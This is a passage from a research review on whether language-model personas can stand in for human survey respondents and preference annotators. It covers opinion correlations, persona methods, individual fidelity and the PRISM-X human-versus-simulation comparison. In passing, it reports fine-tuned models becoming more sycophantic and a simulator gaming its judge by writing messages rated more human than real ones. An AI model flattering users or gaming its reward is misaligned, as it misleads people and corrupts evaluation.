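| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the furthest from people on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. That cannot explain the whole pattern, since Suchecki and Florès asked the model each question separately and still found too much correlation.

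Bang and colleagues interpret the result using an old finding in political science, that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only those who follow politics closely tend to hold a consistent set of views. Simulated respondents answer as if nearly all of them belonged to that minority. The European data fit this interpretation, since 55% of the real respondents were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5% of the respondents simulated by Gemini and 8% of those simulated by GPT-5-mini.

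Correcting the spread of answers does not necessarily correct the correlations between them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Persona prompting reduced the spread below that of the model without a persona. Versions of the model trained on Reddit posts by members of each group had more spread, often more than people do, and their answers to single questions were closer to the human ones. But they reproduced the pattern of correlations even less well, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.16 for persona prompting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999. Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the averages of only ten groups, so the scores describe differences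 between groups, not between individuals.

Giving a model a persona does not reliably make its answers more accurate. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models up to eight facts about each American respondent to the World Values Survey. Llama-2-13B matched the person's actual answer 37.0% of the time without the facts and 36.6% with them. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 39.1% and 39.8%, and random guessing scored 27.3%. The personas mostly redistributed the errors, with the largest changes in small groups. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may make better use of the facts.

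### Random answers are not individual answers

An obvious way to make simulated people less alike is to add randomness, and it can appear to work. Suppose the correlation between two evenly split choices is 0.8, and a researcher flips each recorded choice with probability f. The correlation falls to

0.8 × (1 − 2f)²

With f = 25%, the rate Dubois and colleagues used in AlpacaFarm, the correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If people's correlation is also 0.2, the simulation matches them on both spread and correlation. But a simulated person who answers the same question twice gives the same answer only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

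Bang and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. They tried raising the temperature (which makes a model's output more random), telling the model to avoid party stereotypes, and giving each persona a life story. On Qwen, these changes brought the correlations closer to the human ones, but stability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When real people in the online study answered again ten days later, they moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, compared with 15% to 18% for the simulated people. When Bang and colleagues forced the same personas to answer consistently, the excess correlation returned.

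Most of Gemma's personas changed sides less often than people did, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as stable as people. Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times and got identical answers in 70.5% of pairs. Its variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that profiles leave unexplained, so asking a model repeatedly does not reproduce the individual differences that profiles miss.

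If an annotator always likes blunt answers about politics but wants long, chatty recipes, a preference-learning method can learn this from enough of her choices. It can learn nothing about her preferences from random label flips like AlpacaFarm's. Simulated annotators with this noise in place of consistent quirks will therefore make detailed personalisation look less worthwhile than it is.

### Where the sameness comes from

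The simplest explanation is that any method that predicts answers from a few facts, not just a language model, will tend towards the typical answer, and typical answers vary less than real ones. Ku and colleagues gave three open models the answers of Taiwanese voters to 28 survey questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. On average, the spread of the predictions was between 67% and 85% of the human spread. For a random forest, a conventional statistical method trained on real answers to the same survey, it was only 72%. Geng and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because adding each person's occupation to the prompt brought the spread closer to the human one.

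Besides leaving out the differences between people with the same profile, the models exaggerate the differences between profiles. Missing information can't explain this exaggeration. A perfect predictor, which would give each persona the average answer of the real people with that profile, would have a variance of 0.19 on Suchecki and Florès's scale. The profile-driven variance of the two models was 0.62 and 0.47.

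Stereotyped links between traits and opinions would produce that exaggeration, because answers that depend largely on the same few values will be correlated. The evidence for such links is fairly good. When Suchecki and Florès asked about personal responsibility for climate change, how much a persona cared about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for people. On reducing income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part for the model and 14% for people, whose country was a better predictor.

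Suchecki and Florès also tested this by removing, for each question, the three facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. About half of the variation due to the profiles disappeared, so the model had been using those facts. However, the list of values always came just before the question in the prompt, which may have added to its influence.

Training towards consensus is another possible cause. RLHF rewards answers that most annotators like, and Suchecki and Florès cite research in which it reduced the variety of a model's output. GPT-3.5's tendency to treat matters of opinion as if they had a correct answer would also be consistent with this explanation. Suchecki and Florès call it plausible but say their results do not establish it, since they did not compare the same model before and after such training.

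The evidence that safety training narrows the spread among simulated annotators is weak. Ku and colleagues tested versions of their three models with the tendency to refuse requests removed. If safety training had been narrowing the spread, it should have widened in all three. Relative to the human spread, it rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in OpenAI's gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma. These versions still have the rest of their preference training, so the result does not count against the consensus explanation.

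### Giving each persona lasting quirks

Small changes to the prompt help only a little. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that rewording questions to make the respectable answer less tempting brought the distribution of answers closer to that of humans on four of eight questions. Bang and colleagues' instruction to avoid party stereotypes reduced the correlation between unrelated issues by at most about 15% and made simulated members of the same party even more alike.

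Bang and colleagues' own remedy, latent-predisposition personas (LPP), adds stable differences between personas instead of noise. Each persona receives a random level of interest in politics and a random importance for each of six values. Personas can also depart from their party's usual positions. One strong Democrat, for example, is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Personas that rarely follow politics have many such departures, and those that follow it closely have none.

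The next step makes each persona consistent. The model gives a probability for every possible answer, and Bang and colleagues raise these probabilities to the power 1/0.15 and rescale them to add up to 1, which turns a 60–40 split between two answers into 94–6. Finally, they adjust the simulated totals within each party to match those from a separate sample of real people. This adjustment requires no individual's answers, although they did use individual answers from one survey to choose the method's settings.

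All the methods were compared at the same stability, 90% of the human level, so that randomness would not make any of them look better. The error in the table is the distance between the simulated and human sets of correlations. Two samples of real people also differ a little, so even a perfect simulator would have some error.

| Survey | Model | Two human samples | LPP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
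| Online study | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Online study | Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey | Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey | Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending | Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six cases. It closed between a fifth and two-thirds of the gap between the best rival's error and the human baseline. In the online study with Qwen, replacing the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines raised the error from 1.68 to 2.10, so the improvement did not come simply from longer prompts.

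On GPT-6.1-Sol, LPP did worse than a plain persona (2.22 against 1.91) after both were matched to each party's totals. The model applied each stated departure to every question on the subject, so the personas' opinions within a subject were twice as correlated as real people's. LPP personas also overreacted to news-style framing of an issue. Their answers on that issue moved by 0.31 to 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for real people.

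A more serious limit for preference learning is that the departures affect only the subjects the prompt names. When Bang and colleagues left two of the five subjects in the online study unstated, opinions on those two were about as over-correlated as with a plain persona (1.53 and 1.55 times the human level). A political survey covers a handful of subjects, but people ask chatbots about anything. The lines that Singh and colleagues added to their profiles come close to a separate quirk for each question. Nobody has yet tested whether LPP makes simulated choices between chatbot responses more like people's.

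### Starting from real survey answers

Invented quirks may still combine in ways that real people's quirks do not. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. It samples 100 people from each of 20 countries and keeps the questions about how people ought to live, leaving out those about facts or personal habits.

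For each person and each group of related questions, a language model received the person's demographics and actual answers. It then wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted those answers and one that did not. A further step expanded the responses to the usual length of a chatbot response. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues used five of the countries to check whether differences between people remained after their survey answers were converted into preference pairs. A simple classifier could identify a person's country from their survey answers 89% of the time and from their preference pairs 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Within each country, the distances between people followed nearly the same distribution before and after the conversion, with a mismatch of about 5% of the average distance. Because the researchers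 normalised the distances first, this is better evidence about how the differences are distributed than about how large they are.

They also trained a small Llama model on each country's pairs and compared its answers to 900 dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of managers' values. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). In a matched comparison on India, training on data built from real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on the same amount of data built from invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. Blind evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' responses more typical of their country than the original model's about 66% of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

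Training also removed much of the diversity. After preference training, the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles. They kept 30% after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred response without comparing it to the other one. This gives some support to the idea that preference training pushes models towards consensus, but supervised fine-tuning lost most of the variation too.

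PLURAL's pairs contain information about what individuals value, which personas built from demographics alone lack. But the survey's participants never saw the dilemmas or the responses. A language model predicted which response a person with those values would prefer, and that prediction may be wrong. For example, someone who told an interviewer that obedience matters in children may still dislike a chatbot that recommends obedience.

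## Can a simulated annotator predict a particular person's choices?

A simulated population can match the totals of a real one on every question and still get every person's choices wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer about banning cars, and so do 50 of the 100 simulated annotators built from their profiles. The totals match even if those 50 simulated annotators represent the 50 people who don't prefer the blunt answer. Individual fidelity is how well a simulated annotator predicts the choices of the particular person it represents, and neither the average nor the spread of the answers measures it.

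A pooled method needs only the totals across annotators, but a personalised method has to learn what one person's choices have in common, and someone then has to judge whether its new responses suit that person. Developers already rely on simulators for this. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) trains a system to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers, using preferences that a Qwen model generated from the readers' profiles. If the model's predictions are wrong, the system learns to satisfy preferences those readers do not have.

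### Splitting a rating into parts

Statisticians separate what a rating says about the item from what it says about the person:

rating = overall mean + item effect + person effect + person-by-item interaction

The item effect is how much better or worse than usual people rate this item. The person effect is how generously this person rates in general. The interaction is whatever those two effects leave unexplained, such as this person's particular liking for this item. Real ratings also contain noise, which changes if the person rates the same item again.

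In this invented example, Maureen and two other people rate three answers about banning cars from 0 to 10:

| | Two blunt sentences | Four balanced paragraphs | Short practical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maureen | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Colin | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The overall mean rating is 5. The blunt answer's ratings average 3 points below that, and Maureen's ratings average 1 point above it, so we would expect her to rate the blunt answer 3. She rates it 5, and the extra 2 points are the interaction.

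Suppose a simulator ignores the profiles and predicts 2, 5 and 8 for everybody. Its predictions correlate at 0.84 with the nine ratings, and it gets eight of the nine pairwise preferences right. It misses Maureen's preference for the blunt answer over the four paragraphs. That is the only preference that departs from the average order, so it is the only one where personalisation could help.

Maureen's tendency to score everything generously does not affect her choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores. Methods that learn from pairs can therefore distinguish one person from another only by the interaction.

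### A baseline that ignores the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether real simulators do better than the one in this example. They compared simulated answers from four published projects with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers to the same question. They then subtracted each question's human average from both the real and the simulated answers and squared the correlation between the remainders, which gives the share of the individual differences that the simulator explains.

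| Dataset | Simulator's accuracy | Accuracy of the averages | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy (18 new studies) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (a long survey) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (American election survey) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy scales run from 0 to 100 but differ between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The averages scored higher in every comparison. The comparison is a little unfair to the simulators, because the averages come from real people's answers to the very question being predicted, which nobody has for a new question. But it shows that a simulator can reach this level of accuracy without distinguishing one person from another.

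Each "digital twin" in Twin-2K-500 is a simulated person built from one real person's answers to hundreds of questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins reached 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89.0%, lower than the 92.6% for the averages.

The twins did contain some information about the particular people they simulated. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy's predictions to other participants, the share of individual differences they explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

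People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their individual differences was stable. Person-by-item interaction made up 54.8 percentage points of this, and the person effect only 6.4. The simulator recovered about a tenth of the stable interaction, while a participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

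### Why richer profiles barely help

Giving the model more information about each person improved its predictions in the Megastudy, but even the best result was far below what people's consistency would allow. GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of individual differences with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with each participant's full earlier survey record, which included personality measures and economic preferences.

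Ahn and colleagues argue that a profile can inform the interaction only if it contains something relevant to the item. The results fit this account. On ten questions about support for policies, the interaction that the simulator recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in individual differences. On 29 questions on other topics, it amounted to 0.4%, although people's answers to both sets were about equally stable.

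Part of the problem may be that the language models make poor use of the records they are given. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0% of individual differences in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models did. However, the regression was also trained on other participants' answers to each question.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar limit in their European survey. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile, but at only 0.28 with the answer of the actual person it described. Real people's answers correlated at just 0.44 with the typical answer for their own profile. So even a model that made the best possible use of the 31 facts in a profile could not predict individuals' answers with a correlation much above 0.44.

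*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that leaving demographics and personality out of the profiles had no consistent effect on how closely the simulation matched people.

Training on human answers made the simulated people more varied but did not make them more accurate individually. In the Megastudy, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the interaction it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in individual differences. In Twin-2K-500, the same share fell from 5.7% to 0.5% with a fine-tuned model.

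### An early warning from personalised judges

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) had already described the problem of profiles containing too little information in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, and called it persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. They gave language models a real person's profile and asked them to pick the answer that person had preferred or given. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time on PRISM, 64% on American opinion surveys and 59% on reactions to distressing news stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

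People also predicted strangers' choices from the same profiles, on 300 survey examples. The majority vote of three people was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. Since people did little better than GPT-4, the profiles were probably responsible for much of GPT-4's error.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues had the model state how certain it was, so that researchers could discard the doubtful cases. On the 120 PRISM pairs where GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80 out of 100, it was right 91% of the time. But those were only about an eighth of the pairs, and they may have been the easy ones. When the researchers reduced each profile to its least important feature, GPT-4 was still certain about 92 pairs and right on 88% of them. Calculated from their counts, its overall accuracy on PRISM was 72.7% with both the full profile and the single feature. GPT-4 seems to have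 been predicting which response most people would like, which is enough to get many pairs right. The profile did matter on the opinion surveys, where accuracy fell from 63% to 59% when only the least important feature remained.

### Learning from a person's own judgments

Optimists about simulation can accept all of this and reply that a short profile is the wrong input, because a person's past choices, ratings or words should predict their next choices much better.

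In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on the kind of judgment that preference-learning methods use. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments comparing pairs of chatbot responses, half about which response was more helpful and half about which was more harmless. Annotators could also answer "neutral", so guessing would be right a third of the time. They also explained their decisions aloud while watching a replay of their work, and the software logged their clicks and reading times.

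For each annotator and task, the researchers set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew between one and eight examples from the other 40. Given these examples, a language model predicted first whether the annotator would have a preference, then which response they would choose. Without examples, the four models tested averaged 45.2% accuracy on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. With examples, they averaged 48.0% and 51.0% across all the kinds of example, gains of 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

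Examples from any annotator might help a model understand the task. To test for this, He and colleagues replaced each annotator's examples with another annotator's. On the items where this comparison was possible, the model scored 47.7% on harmlessness with the person's own examples and 45.0% with someone else's. On helpfulness, it scored 51.5% and 47.1%, respectively. This is good evidence that the examples carried information about the individual.

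The spoken explanations were the most useful addition. With eight examples and their explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points better than without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, 5.8 points better. The logs of clicks and reading times generally made predictions worse.

But across all the set-ups, the method was not significantly better than always predicting each annotator's own most common answer. If someone says "neutral" half the time, their answers can be predicted fairly well without reading the responses. The design may have contributed, because He and colleagues balanced the examples between "neutral" and other answers where they could, which hid how often each person actually said "neutral".

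The hardest items were the roughly one-fifth where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The simulator matched the annotator on 36.7% of these for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. He et al. point out that always predicting the majority answer would score zero here. But random guessing would score 33.3%, so the simulator recovered very little of what made these annotators different. The researchers did not ask anyone to repeat their judgments, so nobody knows how much better a simulator could have done. *PRISM-X*, by Kirk et al., does provide a ceiling, based on people's own consistency.

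*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from past ratings. The study used 321 Japanese schoolchildren's ratings of AI-written feedback on their biology answers, given on a three-point scale for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. Without any of a student's earlier ratings, the correlation between simulated and real ratings was around 0.1 for many of the six models. With six of the student's earlier evaluations, it rose for every model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest at 0.479.

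Some of that improvement may come from the person effect. The correlation pools ratings from all the students, so a simulator can raise it by learning that one student gives everything top marks and another is hard to please. Knowing this would help predict ratings but not which of two explanations a student would choose.

The same study found that a simulator can get better at predicting individuals' ratings without getting better at predicting the group's. Adding students' own ratings often did not help the larger models rank the types of feedback as the students did on average, and sometimes made their rankings worse. Adding personality profiles had inconsistent effects, raising the correlation with the group's ratings from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowering it from 0.53 to 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

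### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that a simulated annotator can predict a particular person's choices. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. Park, Zou and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5.

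The researchers then had the model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each participant, after removing the question being predicted from its input:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
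| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given both | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographics predicted people's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer, as the critics would predict. Using both the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and people's own consistency. It also made the simulations more individual. A simulation based on demographics matched a simulation given no information on 75% of answers and matched the real person on only 61%. With the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%.

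Park and colleagues therefore beat a baseline that ignores the person, which Ahn and colleagues found very difficult. A likely reason is that the simulations had relevant information, including each person's answers to many related questions about politics, religion and family. The interview stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Opus 5.5 is also much newer than the models in Ahn and colleagues' datasets, so it may have made better use of the information.

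The results for the games were very different. Within each game, the correlation between the amounts that simulated and real participants gave or kept averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart. The simulations tended to choose whatever earned the most money, and richer information about the person did not correct this. Choosing between two chatbot responses is like answering a survey in that no money is at stake, but, as in the games, the person is making a decision about something in front of them. Park and colleagues did not test such choices, so it is unclear whether their survey results or their game results are the better guide.

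Several of the researchers are founders of or shareholders in companies that sell simulations of people. They collected the data before those companies existed, and they report the failure in the games as plainly as the success on the survey.

Other researchers train models on large collections of human choices. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Centaur, a model trained on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. This training improved its predictions for participants outside the training data and for new tasks, but the choices were not between chatbot responses. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) is closer to preference learning, and its results were less encouraging. It trained models on individual annotators' ratings of texts. For annotators whose ratings were not in the training data, adding demographics made almost no difference compared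 with using the text alone.

### Sounding like someone

A simulator may also learn to write like a person without learning to choose like them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model to write the next message in a conversation as a particular user. During training, a larger model saw the user's earlier messages, the real next message and the simulated one. It rated from 1 to 7 which of the two the person was more likely to have written, with 7 meaning it was sure that the simulated one was real. For a rating s, the reward was

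(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 was there because early versions had learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones.

People then tried to tell the real message from the simulated one. In chatbot conversations from PRISM, they picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time. In Reddit discussions they did so 50% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. When the model was trained only to imitate users' messages, the figures were 49% for PRISM and 41% for Reddit.

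This result is remarkable for style, but the content was often quite different. One version's messages scored 4.7 out of 100 for similarity to what the person had written in the chatbot conversations, and 3.3 on Reddit. Low scores are partly to be expected, since someone could continue a conversation in many ways. Still, Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that a model can do well at sounding human without doing well at matching content.

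They did not test whether their simulated users preferred the same responses as the real ones, although they could have done so with PRISM's record of real choices. The training is a good way to produce realistic users for a chatbot to talk to, but until someone runs that test, there is no particular reason to use them to grade its responses.

### When the simulator does the method's job

The more a simulator depends on someone's past choices, the more it resembles the methods it is supposed to test. PersonaJudge works from up to eight of a person's past choices, and so does FSPO, the few-shot method of Singh and colleagues. If PersonaJudge graded FSPO using the same eight choices, both might wrongly infer that a person likes bluntness because she disliked one long answer about parking. FSPO's response would then get a high grade even though she would be unhappy with it.

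A simulator would be a more useful judge if it had relevant information about the person that the method lacked. Interviews like Park and colleagues' could provide this, and they need not be very long. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, but the cost per judgment would be much lower if the resulting simulation could grade hundreds of responses. Before relying on those grades, a researcher would still need to compare some of them with the same people's choices between chatbot responses.

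## What happens when real users judge the same methods

Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X* compares people's judgments of chatbots with those of a language model simulating the same people. In 2025 the researchers went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had recorded their preferences in the PRISM study two years earlier. Each participant judged four models without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o simulated each participant in a matching experiment.

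AlpacaFarm measured its correlation of 0.98 on methods that aim at a consensus, and FSPO did not show its participants a competing personalised method. In this experiment, people compared a personalised method with a pooled method trained on the same choices.

### Four models and a blind test

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with no further training. The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO training on everyone's choices in PRISM. The personalised model learned from the same choices with P-DPO, Li and colleagues' method. The prompted model had no extra training but received a written description of the user. For half the participants, this was only their demographics. For the other half, it included a summary GPT-4o wrote from their stated preferences and past conversations. Half of the prompted models ran on a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama.

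Each participant had four rounds of conversation, one each about anything they liked, something tied to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription.

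The personalised model was trained on two-year-old choices, which might have put it at a disadvantage. But 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still held.

### What people preferred

| Model | Picked as best first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
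| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the base model, and the base model to the prompted one. Personalisation itself added little. The pooled model had three-quarters of the personalised model's lead in ratings, and the remaining 1.5 points were only just statistically significant. When people ranked the models after talking to them, the difference between the pooled and personalised models was not significant (p = 0.31).

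Kirk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gain. People may share more preferences than personalisation assumes. Also, the pooled model may already adapt to people through their questions, because people who ask about the same subjects often want similar answers. If participants returned to the topics they had raised in 2023, the pooled model had in effect already been trained on their tastes.

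The prompted model's poor showing should not count against prompting in general, because the researchers used small open models and did not tune the instructions. They expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. The prompted model also wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters, against 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the prompted model no longer ranked significantly below the base model. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

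Human judgments also have weaknesses. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree) and more inclined to act like a friend than a tool. People rated replies with these traits higher, even when the replies were the same length. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits may do harm over months of use, which a two-minute conversation can't show.

### The same experiment with GPT-4o as the users

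For each participant, GPT-4o received their demographics, statement of how an AI should behave and description of their values. In one version of the simulation, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In another, it got only the topic instructions instead of the conversations, talked with the four models itself and ranked them. The second version is closer to how benchmarks work, because a benchmark for a new method has no human conversations for the simulator to read.

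To get an overall order, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and to each set of simulated ones. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists. Each model has a positive worth w, and

P(A ranked first) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D)

The same rule then applies to the three remaining models, and so on. The simulated worths correlated with the human worths at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations.

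The simulation did far worse on individual rankings. The table covers 1,855 rounds from 497 people and gives Kendall's tau averaged over rounds. The last column is the share of model pairs in the same order, calculated from tau.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 61% |
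| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 56% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 79% |
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 | 50% |

The third row measures human self-consistency. The researchers converted each person's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in the same round. Because people answered the two questions close together, the comparison measures how well two ways of asking agree and is only weak evidence of whether preferences last. People would probably have matched themselves less often if they had ranked the same conversations again two weeks later. The simulator's shortfall against lasting preferences may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, though 32% is far below 69%.

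### A right order from mostly wrong rankings

The two results are consistent if most of the simulator's errors favour no particular model, as defenders of simulated annotators predicted. In that case, even 56% agreement on pairs is enough to recover the order of the models over nearly two thousand rounds.

The figures for individual users look even weaker next to a rule that ignores the user. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report for the final rankings imply that people put the personalised model first about 33% of the time, the pooled model 31%, the base model 20% and the prompted model 16%. Predicting that order for every user would identify the favourite 33% of the time and, if the lower places followed the same odds, give a tau of about 0.2. GPT-4o did no better than this when it held its own conversations. With the human transcripts, it identified the favourite more often, but its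 tau was about the same. Ahn and colleagues found the same with survey answers, where averages beat the digital twins.

GPT-4o's rankings may still have contained some information about the individual. A simulator that assigned rankings at random, in the same proportions as the human rankings, would have a tau of only about 0.06. The rest of the 0.11 probably came from the profiles or from differences between the topics.

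The simulated rankings may also have matched the human order overall because GPT-4o and people share some general tastes. Length, sycophancy and specific detail raised a model's chance of first place by similar amounts in the human and simulated rankings. The fine-tuned models had more of all three, so an annotator with these tastes would rank them highest without knowing anything about the user. Such a simulator can detect that one method produces more appealing answers than another. The case that matters for personalisation, a method that suits each user better without being more appealing in general, is harder for it to detect.

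### Only four models, and two of them nearly tied

The correlation of 0.98 is calculated from only four points. It is unlikely to be due to luck. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one of 0.98 or more would occur about once in a hundred tries. But most of the correlation comes from the gap between the two fine-tuned models and the other two. If a simulator matched the human shares exactly except for swapping the top two, giving the personalised model 31% and the pooled model 33%, the correlation would still be 0.98.

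When GPT-4o read the human conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, with a correlation of 0.99. When it held its own conversations, it reproduced the human ranking in full. When it started from the participant's real opening message, it ranked the prompted model above the base model, with a correlation of 0.95.

For a researcher working on personalisation, the order of the top two matters most, because it decides whether adapting to individuals is worthwhile. But the swap shouldn't count as a serious error, because people barely separated these two models either, and a second group of 530 might well have reversed them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether simulated users can tell a personalised method from a pooled one. Settling that would require a personalised method and a pooled one that people clearly tell apart.

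GPT-4o ranked the prompted model last in two of the three versions, as people did. This partly tests another objection, that a simulated annotator working from a profile will favour a method that also works from one. The result suggests that any such bias isn't always strong enough to reverse a ranking. It doesn't rule the bias out, because GPT-4o would have marked the prompted model down for its short replies anyway, and in the third version it ranked the prompted model above the base model.

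### The first model on the list

Much of the noise in the simulated rankings came from the order in which GPT-4o read the conversations. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every round, so each position should have held the favourite 25% of the time.

| Ranked best | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 33.8% | 15.0% |
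| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 44.9% | 7.2% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was about six times as likely to prefer the first model as the last, although it was instructed not to let the order influence its ranking. People slightly favoured the last model.

Because of the shuffling, this bias favoured no model overall. It made individual rankings less accurate but barely changed the totals. If a benchmark always listed the new method first, the same bias would give that method a large false lead.

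### Different conversations

A simulated user's messages also affect a test, because the models under test respond to them. GPT-4o and the participants had the same four topic instructions but raised different subjects. GPT-4o tended to raise long-running policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models avoid starting such conversations. People also asked about events more recent than GPT-4o's training data.

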